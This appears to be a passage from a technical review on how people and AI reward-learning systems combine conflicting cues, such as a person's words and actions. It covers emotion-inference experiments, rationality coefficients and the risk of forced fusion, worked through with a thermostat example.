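People also respond to conflict by recalibrating, which means changing how they later interpret one of the senses. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, argue that the common-source posterior helps control this process. If a light and a sound come from the same place but seem to be apart, one of the senses must be wrong and should change, whereas if they come from different places, the gap is not an error.

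Kayser and Heuer tested a version of this idea in two experiments, analyzing data from 19 and 21 people. Participants saw a cloud of dots and heard a tone, pointed to where they heard the tone, and then said whether the dots and the tone came from the same source. On the next trial, they located a tone played without dots.

When people reported one source, the dots shifted where they heard the tone, but there was no significant shift when they reported two and the tone was clear. We should expect some of this difference even if the judgement about sources had no effect on hearing, because noise that happens to move the perceived sound towards the light also makes a common source seem more likely, as in Körding and colleagues' second experiment.

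The next tone, played without dots, also seemed slightly displaced in the direction of the earlier dots. But this aftereffect didn't depend significantly on whether people had reported one source or two. The Bayes factor against any dependence was about 8 in the first experiment and 1,300 in the second, although the effect of the judgement narrowly missed significance in the first. So people seem to start recalibrating even after concluding that the signals have different sources. Kayser and Heuer suggest that a single judgement matters little because recalibration depends on evidence about sources that builds up over a longer period. If so, evidence for a common source could still control recalibration in the long run.

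Recalibration can also create conflicts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the lights spanned 40 degrees and the sounds only 30. Participants' answers suggested that they stretched the positions of the sounds by a factor of 1.40, close to the 1.33 that would make the ranges equal. According to the fitted model, a light and a sound that were both 15 degrees to the right would therefore seem about 6 degrees apart.

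An assistant that adjusted its reading of a person's statements after every mismatch could make a similar mistake. Suppose the person says "18" but chooses a setting of 23, because the statement reflects what they think is proper and the setting reflects what is comfortable. If the assistant treats each five-degree gap as an error in the statement, it will learn to read "18" as 23. It will then no longer detect the conflict, and it will lose the evidence of the person's standard for the household.

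## How people combine signals about another person's mind

In most of the experiments so far, people judged physical things, such as where a sound came from or how steeply a surface sloped. The assistant has to judge what someone wants, which nobody can see or hear. *Cue Integration* (Zaki, 2013) proposed that people make both kinds of judgment by combining imperfect cues, giving more weight to the ones they think are more reliable.

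### A crying gold medallist

Zaki's example is a woman who is sobbing uncontrollably. Most people would assume that she is miserable, until they learn that she has just won an Olympic gold medal. The medal is a cause of her emotion and the crying is an effect of it. Zaki combines them as

p(happy | crying, medal) ∝ p(crying | happy) × p(happy | medal) × p(happy),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Happy people rarely cry, so the first factor is small, but Zaki expects the near-certainty that medals make people happy to outweigh it.

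As in perception, no type of cue always matters most. In Zaki's account, people favour whichever cue is more reliable at the time, as they favour hearing over sight in the dark. Some psychologists had argued instead that people judge emotions mostly from the face, and others that context matters more. When cues conflict, people may also reinterpret one of them, or reach a conclusion that neither suggests alone. For example, someone with a happy face and a sad voice might seem embarrassed. Embarrassment isn't halfway between happy and sad, so this is more like the McGurk effect than like averaging two positions.

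A cue is also weaker evidence when something else could explain it. Suppose a stranger scowls at you on the subway. If 10% of strangers feel contempt for you, and 80% of those scowl but only 5% of the others do, the scowl raises the probability of contempt to 64%. In a sweltering carriage, perhaps 90% of contemptuous people scowl and so do 60% of everyone else, so the scowl raises the probability only to 14%. This is close to inferring separate sources, since the scowl probably reflects the heat and not the stranger's opinion of you. But here you have to know about the heat, whereas in the causal inference model a wide gap between cues is enough to suggest a second source.

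Zaki acknowledges that the analogy has limits. We can only sense light by seeing it, whereas we can interpret the same action through a stereotype or by imagining how we would feel ourselves. A more serious problem is that researchers can measure where a light is, but not what a person feels. Zaki answers that a model only needs to describe what observers believe, such as how often they think happy people cry. Researchers can then test the theory by checking whether people's judgements are consistent with their beliefs, but this doesn't establish whether the judgements are correct.

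### From the outcome to the emotion to the face

Zaki called the evidence for his proposal preliminary. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, turned it into a model and tested it. They assume that observers believe in a causal chain, in which an outcome *o* produces an emotion *e*, and the emotion produces a facial expression *f*. The probability of all three is then

p(o, e, f) = p(o) × p(e | o) × p(f | e).

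Once the observer knows the outcome and the face, only the last two factors depend on the emotion. Bayes' rule replaces p(f | e) with p(e | f) / p(e), apart from a constant, which gives

p(e | o, f) ∝ p(e | o) × p(e | f) / p(e).

The formula divides by the prior because the judgement from the outcome and the judgement from the face each include it, and it should count only once. Suppose observers think that 60% of all athletes are happy after a final, compared with 98% of those who have won gold and 10% of those who are crying. For a crying winner, the formula gives 0.98 × 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.163 for happy and 0.02 × 0.90 / 0.40 = 0.045 for not happy, so the probability that she is happy is 0.163 / (0.163 + 0.045) = 78%. Zaki's version, which counts the prior twice, would give 84%.

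The chain also assumes that an outcome affects the face only through the emotion. This is questionable for the medallist, because people who have just won gold often cry with joy. If happy and unhappy winners were equally likely to cry, her tears would not be evidence either way and the probability would stay at 98%. In *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) suggest that observers may believe in a direct link from situation to expression. For instance, people probably expect someone who is angry with their boss to look different from someone who is angry with another driver.

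Ong and colleagues tested the model with a simple gambling game. Participants watched a cartoon character spin a wheel with three possible prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100, and rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions, on scales from 1 to 9. In the first experiment, 100 people saw only the prize. Their ratings depended on the amount won and on how it compared with the wheel's average payout. For a given prize, each dollar below the average lowered happiness ratings about three times as much as each dollar above the average raised them.

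In the second experiment, Ong and colleagues hid the result of the spin, showed 122 new participants the character's emotions instead, and asked them to judge how likely each prize was. The researchers predicted these judgments by applying Bayes' rule to the ratings from the first experiment, and the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.81. People therefore seem to use the same beliefs to reason from outcomes to emotions and back.

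### When the face or the words contradict the outcome

The third experiment, with 465 participants, added 18 computer-generated faces. On a third of trials people saw only the prize, on a third only the face, and on the rest both. The researchers paired faces and prizes at random, so a character might scowl after winning the top prize. A fourth experiment, with 150 people, replaced the faces with exclamations such as "awesome", "meh" and "dang". In both experiments, Ong and colleagues used the single-cue trials to predict ratings on the trials with both cues, much as Ernst and Banks had done for sight and touch.

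The table compares the combined model with two simpler ones, in which people use only the outcome or only the other cue. It gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's ratings.

| Trials with both cues | Face or words only | Outcome only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, all trials | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Unhappy face, largest prize | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Happy face, smallest prize | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
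| Words, all trials | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Negative words, largest prize | −0.15 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The combined model did best overall in both experiments, but its advantage was less clear when the signals conflicted. When a happy face accompanied the smallest prize, a model that used only the face did about as well. The outcome-only model did about as well as the combined one when negative words accompanied the largest prize, and also when positive words accompanied the smallest prize, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.52. The combined model had a noticeably higher correlation than both simpler models only for unhappy faces with the largest prize, and even then its confidence interval overlapped with that of the outcome-only model.

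Still, the combined model was at or near the top in every case, while each simpler model failed badly in at least one. With faces, it also explained why the positive cue tended to have more influence. Ratings of happy faces varied about as much as if people were choosing among three equally likely points on the scale, whereas ratings of unhappy faces varied as much as if they were choosing among six. Happy faces were therefore more reliable cues, so the formula gave them more weight. Ong and colleagues warn that this may be true only of their gambling game.

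In the model, one emotion accounts for both the reaction to the prize and the expression, so the prior probability of a common source is effectively 1. The model therefore can't represent a character who is disappointed with the prize and says "awesome" to be polite. Its answer needn't lie midway between conflicting cues, though, because a cue whose ratings are widely spread has little influence.

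People who heard only "dang" rated the character's happiness at 2.66. For one large win, the average rating was 8.18 without any words and 8.75 when the character also said "dang", which is higher than any average of the two separate ratings could be. Ong and colleagues suggest that some people took the word as sarcasm or exaggeration. If so, the win turned "dang" into evidence of happiness. An assistant that converts each sentence into a number before looking at what the person did would miss this effect.

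### Realistic situations and ambiguous faces

Faces may be less informative outside a cartoon game. In a later review, *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (2019), the same three researchers note that intensely good and intensely bad events can produce similar expressions. Goel and colleagues tested the combined model on 604 photographs of professional actors, each paired with the scenario the actor had been asked to play. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as someone backs a Porsche into his Harley. About 2,500 people had rated 13 emotions from a photograph, its scenario or both.

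This time the situation alone predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for the combined model and 0.66 for the face alone. The small difference between the first two disappeared when the researchers used ratings of certainty instead of intensity, but adding the face clearly didn't help.

Part of the reason may be that the cues weren't independent. The actors had read the scenarios before posing, so a face may have mostly repeated information from the scenario. Suppose the face and the scenario each suggest anger with a probability of 40% and the 12 other emotions with 5% each. With a flat prior, the formula would raise anger to 84%. If people see the face as a weak repetition of the scenario, their answer should stay near 40%, and the situation-only model will fit better. Average intensity ratings are also an imperfect substitute for probabilities, since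 the biker can be both angry and surprised.

The combined model beat the situation-only model only for happiness and amusement, and these exceptions support the idea that people weight cues by reliability. In an earlier analysis of the same ratings, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and Gendron (2022), in *Modeling Cue-integration in Emotion Inferences*, calculated the share of faces and scenarios that people rated as strongly showing each emotion. The shares were 9% of faces and 11% of scenarios for happiness, 2% of each for amusement, and 1% of faces and 13% of scenarios for fear. People therefore seem to have used the face mainly when it was about as informative as the scenario. However, this measure doesn't separate how informative a cue is from how intense an emotion it suggests, and the researchers calculated it to explain differences they had already found.

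People also differed in which cues they used. In a nationally representative sample, the situation-only model fitted best for 77% of participants, the combined model for 20% and the face-only model for 4%. In another sample, tested twice two weeks apart, people's reliance on the situation and their tendency to combine cues were moderately stable. A model that fits average ratings may therefore describe only a minority of the people who gave them.

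These photographs and scenarios were meant to go together, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people handle conflicting cues. Goel and colleagues chose them partly because they distrust studies that pair, for example, a frightened face with an infuriating situation. Such obvious mismatches may lead participants to assume that only one cue can be right and to ignore the other. If so, the conflict trials in the gambling game may exaggerate how often people ignore a cue in everyday life.

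### When a claim contradicts what children see

The assistant's problem is closer to that of someone who hears a claim and then sees events contradict it. Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) studied this with four- and five-year-olds in *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*. An adult showed each child a machine that lit up and played music when certain blocks were on top of it, and said that one of two blocks was better at making it go. She told some children that she had played with the blocks a lot and really knew which was better, and told others that she had never played with them and was guessing.

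In the main experiment, she then left the room and a second adult tried both blocks. The recommended block worked on two of six attempts and the other on two of three, so the recommended block had a lower success rate even though each worked twice. In a second experiment, the recommended block never worked and the other always did. The table shows how many children favoured the recommended block.

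| What the children saw | Adult who knew | Adult who guessed |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Recommended block worked 2 times in 6, the other 2 in 3 | 10 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Recommended block worked 0 times in 6, the other 6 in 6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Both sources influenced the children. The same mixed demonstration persuaded nearly every child who had heard a guess, but only about half of those who had heard a confident claim. The confident claim had convinced every child on its own, but it had no effect against a perfect record.

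The numbers even roughly fit Bayes' rule, in which independent evidence multiplies the odds. Among children who heard a guess, the mixed demonstration reduced the odds in favour of the recommended block from 11:5 to 2:17, a factor of about 19. If it had the same effect on children who heard the confident claim, their final odds of 10:9 imply odds of about 21:1 before the demonstration. At those odds, about 15 of the 16 children who heard the confident claim but saw no demonstration would follow the adult, and all 16 did. But the groups were small, and the questions differed slightly. Children who saw no demonstration chose a block to try, while the others said which was better.

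The 10-to-9 split doesn't show that any individual child combined the two sources. Each child chose only once between two blocks, so the split could mean that all of them were torn, or that about half believed the adult and the rest believed the demonstration. Bridgers and colleagues interpret the results as integration, which is plausible.

The children also changed their opinion of the adult. She returned with two new blocks and, in every condition, claimed to know which was better. Only 21 of the 38 children who had seen the mixed demonstration followed her advice, as did 22 of the 32 who had seen the perfect contrast. When nothing had contradicted her earlier, all 16 children had trusted the same confident claim. The children who had seen her contradicted didn't systematically choose the opposite block, so they probably thought her advice was uninformative rather than reliably wrong.

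They were less sensitive to how she had been wrong. A complete contradiction didn't reduce their trust more than a partial one, and they trusted her no less after a confident error than after a bad guess. An ideal observer should be warier of someone who was sure and mistaken, because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Bridgers and colleagues cite a study of eyewitness testimony by Tenney and co-authors in which adults, but not children, took this into account.

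### Reliability without sensory noise

In perception, a cue is usually unreliable because the signal is blurred, faint or hard to measure. The children in Bridgers's experiment heard the guess as clearly as the confident claim, but the two statements differed in how much the speaker knew. Similarly, the assistant might hear "18 degrees" perfectly from two people, one who has lived in the house for years and one who moved in yesterday. If it doubles the standard deviation for the newcomer's statement from 1.5 to 3 degrees, the statement's weight falls from 0.31 to 0.10, and the weighted average of 18 and 23 rises from 21.5 to 22.5.

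The mathematics is the same whatever causes the scatter, but reliability is much harder to measure than in a perception experiment. Ong and colleagues had no true emotion to compare the ratings with and too few trials to model each person separately, so they pooled participants and measured reliability by the spread of ratings. A cue that everybody misreads in the same way would therefore count as very reliable.

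A cue's reliability can also depend on who gives it. Zaki describes a socially anxious martial artist who laughs when she is nervous and doesn't much mind being kicked. A stranger would misread her laughter, but a friend could learn that it is a poor sign of happiness. The assistant could likewise learn how loosely a particular person talks about temperature, although it would need independent evidence of what they prefer.

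Without such evidence, a wide gap between a person's words and actions could mean either that the statements are unreliable, as the children concluded about the adult's advice, or that the statements and actions reflect different things. An assistant that attributes every conflict to careless speech will treat the person's statements as increasingly noisy. Because a gap is weaker evidence of separate sources when the cues are noisier, the assistant will become less and less able to recognise separate sources.

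### Averaging, choosing a cue or separating the sources

Overall, the results of the gambling experiments fit combining cues better than relying on a single cue. But in several conditions where the cues conflicted, and in the ratings of actors, relying on a single cue fits about as well or better. The two are hard to tell apart from pooled ratings, for the same reason they were hard to tell apart from the children's 10-to-9 split. Researchers would need to examine the distribution of each person's ratings, as Wozny and colleagues did for sounds and lights.

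None of these experiments tests whether people average or discount conflicting signals, or instead attribute them to separate sources. In the block experiments, the claim and the demonstration were about the same question, so a child who rejected the claim had to treat it as a mistake. In the emotion experiments, participants rated what the character felt but never said whether the words or the face reflected that feeling or something else.

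A direct test could show participants a character who wins slightly less money each time but always says "awesome." After each prize, participants would rate how the character felt about it and what impression the character wanted to give. If people infer separate sources for the conflicting signals, the word should raise ratings of the character's feelings after a moderate disappointment but have almost no effect on them after a severe one, while still influencing ratings of the intended impression. If people simply treat the word as unreliable, it should lose its influence on both ratings.

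## Combining a person's words and actions in AI systems

The experiments on how people infer each other's mental states did not establish whether observers trace conflicting signals to separate sources. Designers of AI systems usually assume from the start that everything a person says and does reflects one goal. This assumption is easy to miss because it is part of how their models turn behaviour into evidence.

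Researchers call this task reward learning. A reward function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. The system has to infer this function from the person's behaviour. If someone prefers a temperature of *s*, for example, we can give a temperature of *x* a reward of −½(*x* − *s*)². The reward is then 0 at the preferred temperature, −0.5 one degree away and −2 two degrees away.

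### Noisily rational choice

People don't always choose what they like best, so a system that took every choice as perfect would learn from their slips. The usual model assumes that people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward:

p(c | r) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)).

In this formula, *c* is the option the person chose, *r* is their reward function, and the sum covers every option *c′* that they could have chosen. The person chooses at random if the rationality coefficient β is 0, and almost always chooses the best option if β is large. Suppose a thermostat offers only 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and the person prefers 21. They will choose 21 about 34% of the time if β is 0.1, 45% if it is 1 and 86% if it is 5.

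The rationality coefficient, β, works like reliability, and in the thermostat case the two are identical. If the person can choose any temperature, the probability of choosing *x* is proportional to exp(−½β(x − s)²), which is a bell curve with a variance of 1/β. A standard deviation of 1.5 degrees therefore corresponds to a β of 0.44, and one of 1 degree to a β of 1. In other problems the errors may not follow a bell curve, but a choice with a higher β still rules out more goals and so has more influence.

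β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, unlike a standard deviation in degrees. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so β = 1 can describe a careful person in one problem and a careless one in another.

### Reading all feedback as choices

Psychologists and economists had long used this model when Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, that AI systems could use it to interpret nearly every kind of human feedback. The system needs the set of options the person chose from, which may be implicit. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot can infer that they preferred it to stop. The system also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into something the robot could do, because a reward function can score a robot's behaviour but not a sentence.

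An instruction maps to all the behaviour consistent with it. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The robot can avoid this overly literal reading by considering what else the person could have said.

In the thermostat case, the person chooses "18 degrees" from the temperatures they could have named, and 23 from the positions of the dial. The sentence grounds to a house at 18 and the setting to a house at 23. The assistant scores both temperatures with the same reward function. This builds in the one-source assumption, because the formula cannot represent separate standards for what is proper and what is comfortable.

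To combine several pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their likelihoods, and allow each its own coefficient:

p(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = p(c₁ | r, β₁) × … × p(cₙ | r, βₙ).

They state that this requires the observations to be conditionally independent given the reward. With the bell curves above, the product is the same one we used to derive reliability-weighted averaging, with β₁ and β₂ in place of r₁ and r₂.

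They also describe a limiting case in which β is infinite and each choice becomes a strict constraint, so the chosen option must be at least as good as every alternative. No preference with a single best temperature can rank both 18 and 23 first, so the system finds no solution and the conflict is hard to overlook. With a finite β, the system always finds a solution because it can attribute any gap to noise.

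The framework is still widely used. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) generally assumes that demonstrations are optimal for the person's "internal" reward function, which is a strong version of the idea that actions show what someone really wants.

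### Forced fusion among separate goals

Many goals are distinct options that can't be averaged, such as three dishes a person might be cooking. Multiplying the likelihoods of the person's words and actions for each dish is still forced fusion. Suppose someone says they want "something light" and then takes beef out of the fridge. The table uses invented likelihoods and treats the three dishes as equally probable beforehand.

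| Goal | Likelihood of "something light" | Likelihood of taking out beef | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 14% |
| Beef soup | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 71% |
| Steak | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 14% |

The words "something light" favour salad and taking out the beef favours steak, but multiplying the probabilities from the two cues favours soup, because neither cue rules it out. Soup is a sensible answer if the person has one dish in mind. But if they said "something light" because they feel they ought to eat less, and took out the beef because they want a steak, soup is neither what they think they should eat nor what they want.

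### An instruction followed by actions

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that combined a language model with this kind of inference. A human character and a robot move around a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, and the human wants one of four coloured gems. At the start, the human may ask the robot for help. An observer who hears the request and watches the moves has to work out which gem the two are trying to get.

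The model starts with a prior of 25% for each gem. For each gem, it computes a joint plan that treats the human and the robot as a single agent with a shared goal. The probability of each move follows the noisily rational formula, in which a move has a higher value if reaching the gem through it takes less effort.

To get the likelihood of the instruction, the program takes the cheapest plan for a gem and keeps only the steps the human would need to mention, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, then supplies the probability of the sentence given those steps, after seven examples of how people phrase such requests. Finally, the program updates the probability of each gem by Bayes' rule after every move. With *g* for the gem, *u* for the instruction, *aₜ* for the moves at step *t* and π for the plan, the result is

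p(g | u, a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ p(g) × p(u | π) × p(a₁ | π) × … × p(aₜ | π).

In one example, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is nearest a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are nearest a blue one. The human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Before anyone moves, the yellow and blue gems become the most likely goals, since someone who wanted the green gem wouldn't need help and someone who wanted the red one would have asked about the red door. The moves that follow show which of the two the human wants.

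Ying and colleagues compared the model with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions while the rest saw only the moves. Each person judged 10 of 20 animated sequences, stopping four or five times in each to select every gem that seemed a likely goal. The table gives the average probability assigned to the correct gem.

| | Before any move | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
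| Model, with the instruction | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| People, moves only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, moves only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The instruction greatly narrowed the possibilities for both people and the model, and the moves resolved most of the remaining uncertainty. The model's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.965 when it used the instructions, but at only 0.87 in a version that ignored them, so people were clearly using the words. The researchers fitted only one parameter, the amount of noise in the moves, and a range of other values worked almost as well as the fitted one.

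But the study provides little evidence about conflicts between words and actions, because the researchers wrote each instruction to suit the moves that followed it. The model also derives the instruction and the moves from a single plan, so if a person asked for the blue door and then walked towards the green gem, it could only treat the request or the walk as a mistake.

Enough steps that favor the green gem could outweigh a request that favors the yellow one, because the model counts the request only once but counts every step. The model assumes a 95% chance that the human speaks when the plan requires help worth mentioning, and a 5% chance otherwise. The fact that the human made a request, leaving aside its wording, therefore counts 19 to 1 against the green gem. If each later step is 1.5 times as probable for someone who wants the green gem as for someone who wants the yellow one, eight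 steps are enough to reverse this, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. Ying and colleagues noticed a related weakness in which extra moments of standing idle could affect the inferred goal.

### Later tests also leave out contradictions

More recent work uses harder language and a wider range of goals, but still mostly tests words and actions that fit together. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) used the same world of doors, keys and gems to test whether language models could act on unclear requests. Of their 20 instructions, eight were clear, six left out necessary information and six had more than one meaning. For instance, the human asks for "a red key for this door" when two red doors stand between them and the gem, so a helpful robot should bring two keys.

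The best version, which used GPT-4o with seven worked examples, identified the intended goal in 85% of scenarios, compared with 80% for the 52 human participants. With roughly the same information as the participants, GPT-4o scored only 50%. Newer models have since replaced it, so the test's design matters more here than the scores. Saad and colleagues deliberately excluded two other kinds of unclear instruction, those containing false information and those irrelevant to the task. They considered these less typical of cooperation and thought including them would turn the test into one of detecting deception or sarcasm.

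This is a reasonable way to study cooperation, but it excludes many possible causes of conflict between a person's words and actions. For example, a person who says 18 and sets 23 may be neither lying nor joking.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that helps someone cook without relying on a fixed list of goals. A language model proposes and discards dishes as the person talks and acts. The system scores possible next steps by how well they fit the likely dishes and the person's stated preferences, then adds the scores using weights the designer can adjust.

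In simulation, the robot made 4.9 mistaken steps per recipe when it used both words and actions without asking questions. A version that ignored language made 11.8, and methods that relied on language made between 11.4 and 13.4. The combined system named the exact dish 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best language-based method. Since this difference is small, the combined system may have made fewer mistakes partly because it planned several steps ahead, which the language-based methods didn't do.

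The researchers paired preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and then picked a recipe that satisfied both, such as a fruit parfait, so no simulated cook contradicted themselves. They also assumed the goal stayed the same throughout, as they do in their later work on inferring goals from actions alone, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026).

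Other recent systems use one cue to fill gaps in the other. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a person shows a robot a path and says "Stay away". The path doesn't reveal which object matters and the words don't name it, but together they suggest that the robot should avoid the laptop. *MIGU* (2026) similarly combines a person's words and pointing into one belief about which object they mean. Combining cues is useful when both are vague and concern the same thing, but this doesn't show that a system should also combine two precise cues that disagree.

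### Estimating the rationality coefficient

Even if words and actions reflect the same goal, a system needs to know how much to trust each. In the research reviewed in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), designers typically set β to 1 or another constant, regardless of the kind of feedback. But giving a demonstration can be much harder than saying which of two options is better, so these two kinds of feedback should often have different values of β.

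Ghosal and colleagues estimated a coefficient, β, for each kind of feedback. They gave the person a known goal, asked for feedback as if that goal were the person's own, and found the value of β that made the responses most probable. This calibration resembles the single-sense trials in perception experiments.

For the thermostat, the assistant might ask someone to pretend that they prefer 21 degrees and to set the dial accordingly on five evenings. If they choose 25, 18, 21, 19 and 25, the squared errors are 16, 9, 0, 4 and 16, which average 9. The best estimate of β is then 1/9, or 0.11, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

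In simulated grid worlds, 20 calibration responses were enough for the fitted coefficient to perform about as well as the true one. It did much better than the default of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy. When the people were more rational than the default implied, the default did little harm. Ghosal and colleagues give three reasons why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it:

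- If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is among the best explanations of their choices whatever value of β the system assumes.
- A higher assumed β makes the system more confident in whatever it infers.
- If the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

In the thermostat example, someone who prefers 21 is 0.80 times as likely to choose 23 as 21 if β is 0.11, 0.14 times as likely if β is 1, and 0.0003 times as likely if β is 4. A system that assumes a β of 4 will therefore almost rule out the person's true preference after they set 23 by mistake once.

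*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a method for inferring rewards from demonstrations, also reports that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality is better than overestimating it. With little data, the method did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less rational than they really were.

The advice to guess low is less helpful with two cues. It still protects against false certainty, but it can upset the balance between words and actions, because the estimate depends on the ratio of the cues' coefficients. Suppose the statement has a standard deviation of 1.5 and a single setting has one of 3, so the right weights are 0.8 and 0.2. An assistant will weight the cues equally if it overestimates the setting's β by a factor of four or underestimates the statement's β by the same factor. Either error gives the same temperature estimate,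 with a true standard deviation of 1.68 instead of the best possible 1.34. The assistant reports a standard deviation of 1.06 in the first case and 2.12 in the second.

Calibrating each channel is therefore worthwhile, and there is no general rule about which will be more reliable. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), five people steered a small robotic airship towards one of eight places by pushing it or calling out directions. Nearly half of the successful trials with pushes needed only one push, whereas trials with voice commands alone failed 37 times out of 100. The voice commands were weak evidence of the destination because each gave only a direction. People would probably have done better by voice if they could have named the destination.

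*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that worked from people's written preferences with agents that worked from their earlier choices. Both kinds of agent seemed to match later choices less well for people whose choices departed more often from expected utility theory, the standard economic model of consistent choice under risk. An assistant that has trouble interpreting someone's settings may therefore also have trouble understanding what they say.

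### When a bias looks like noise

Real people have systematic biases as well as random lapses. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards in the first two cases but not in the third. Even in those two cases, the inferred rewards were often much worse than those from a system that knew the exact bias.

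They also tested seven real users, who found demonstrations difficult because the controls were slippery. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, made no difference with comparisons, and helped most when the system chose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with the simulations.

Calibration could miss the conflict in the thermostat case altogether. Once the assistant tells someone which temperature to aim for, the person no longer has to choose between what is proper and what is comfortable. Their errors show how carefully they use the dial, but not whether their everyday words and settings have the same source. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a more practical difficulty, that calibration requires getting a person to adopt a given goal.

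Calibration can also misclassify a steady error as noise. Suppose the thermostat hangs beside a radiator, so the heating cuts out early and the person always has to set the dial three degrees too high. The average squared error is again 9, and the fitted β is again 0.11. These figures are a fair guide to a single setting, which may be three degrees off. But averaging many settings reduces noise without reducing the radiator's effect.

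### One sentence against a hundred settings

In the calculations so far, the assistant treated the whole run of settings as one cue with a standard deviation of 1. Goal-inference systems more often multiply in a new likelihood for every action, as Ying and colleagues' model does. Suppose the person says "18" once, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and then chooses *n* settings that average 23, each with a standard deviation of 3. The statement's reliability is still 0.44, and that of the settings is n/9, so the estimate is

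(0.44 × 18 + (n/9) × 23) / (0.44 + n/9).

A single setting has a quarter of the statement's reliability, so four settings together match it, and a hundred outweigh it by 25 to 1. The middle columns of the table assume that the errors in the settings are independent. The last two assume that part of the error is the same in every setting. That shared part has a standard deviation of 2, and the rest varies from setting to setting. The total error in one setting still has a standard deviation of 3.

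| Number of settings | Estimate, independent errors | Standard deviation | Estimate, partly shared errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0 | 1.34 | 19.0 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 0.80 | 19.7 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 22.8 | 0.29 | 19.8 | 1.20 |

Someone who adjusts the dial three times a day will make a hundred settings in about a month. An assistant that assumes the errors in those settings are independent will then be 95% sure that the preference lies between 22.2 and 23.4 degrees, and what the person said will have almost no effect on its estimate. If the errors are partly shared, a hundred settings provide little more information than ten, and the estimate never exceeds 19.8 degrees, no matter how many the person makes.

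The assistant's certainty thus comes mostly from assuming that the settings are independent. If they all reflect the same radiator, habit or chilly housemate, the assistant counts one bias a hundred times and gives it more weight than the sentence. Heavy-tailed likelihoods wouldn't help, because they favour the majority, and here the sentence would be the outlier.

The independence assumption is part of the system's model of the person, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even arbitrarily small errors in such a model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In the paper's experiments, however, the inferred rewards steadily improved as the model got closer to how people really behaved.

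### How recent systems set the balance

One way to prevent swamping is to rank the cues. *IntenBot* (2026), a system for directing a robot by voice, gaze and pointing, always gives voice commands the highest priority and treats the other two equally. Under this rule, no number of settings could override "18 degrees". But always ranking speech first amounts to giving it unlimited reliability, which would be a poor choice for the airship.

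A more flexible approach is to vary β from one observation to the next. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and developers train a reward model on the results. Developers normally use the same β for all the comparisons. The paper proposes lowering it for judgements that a bias has probably distorted, so that they count for less. An assistant could likewise discount settings from evenings when it knew there were guests in the house.

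*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, so the data and the noise models determine how much it counts, and nobody has to choose the weights by hand. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is close to the best possible, the method scored at least 93 in four simulated tasks. Learning a separate reward from each kind of feedback and averaging the results scored between 47 and 94.

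They then made one kind of feedback at a time noisier than the model assumed. When the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were noisier, the system kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds, because the other feedback compensated. When the demonstrations were noisier, the score fell from 100 to 38 in one world and to 50 in the other. The system had received only one demonstration in each world, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals.

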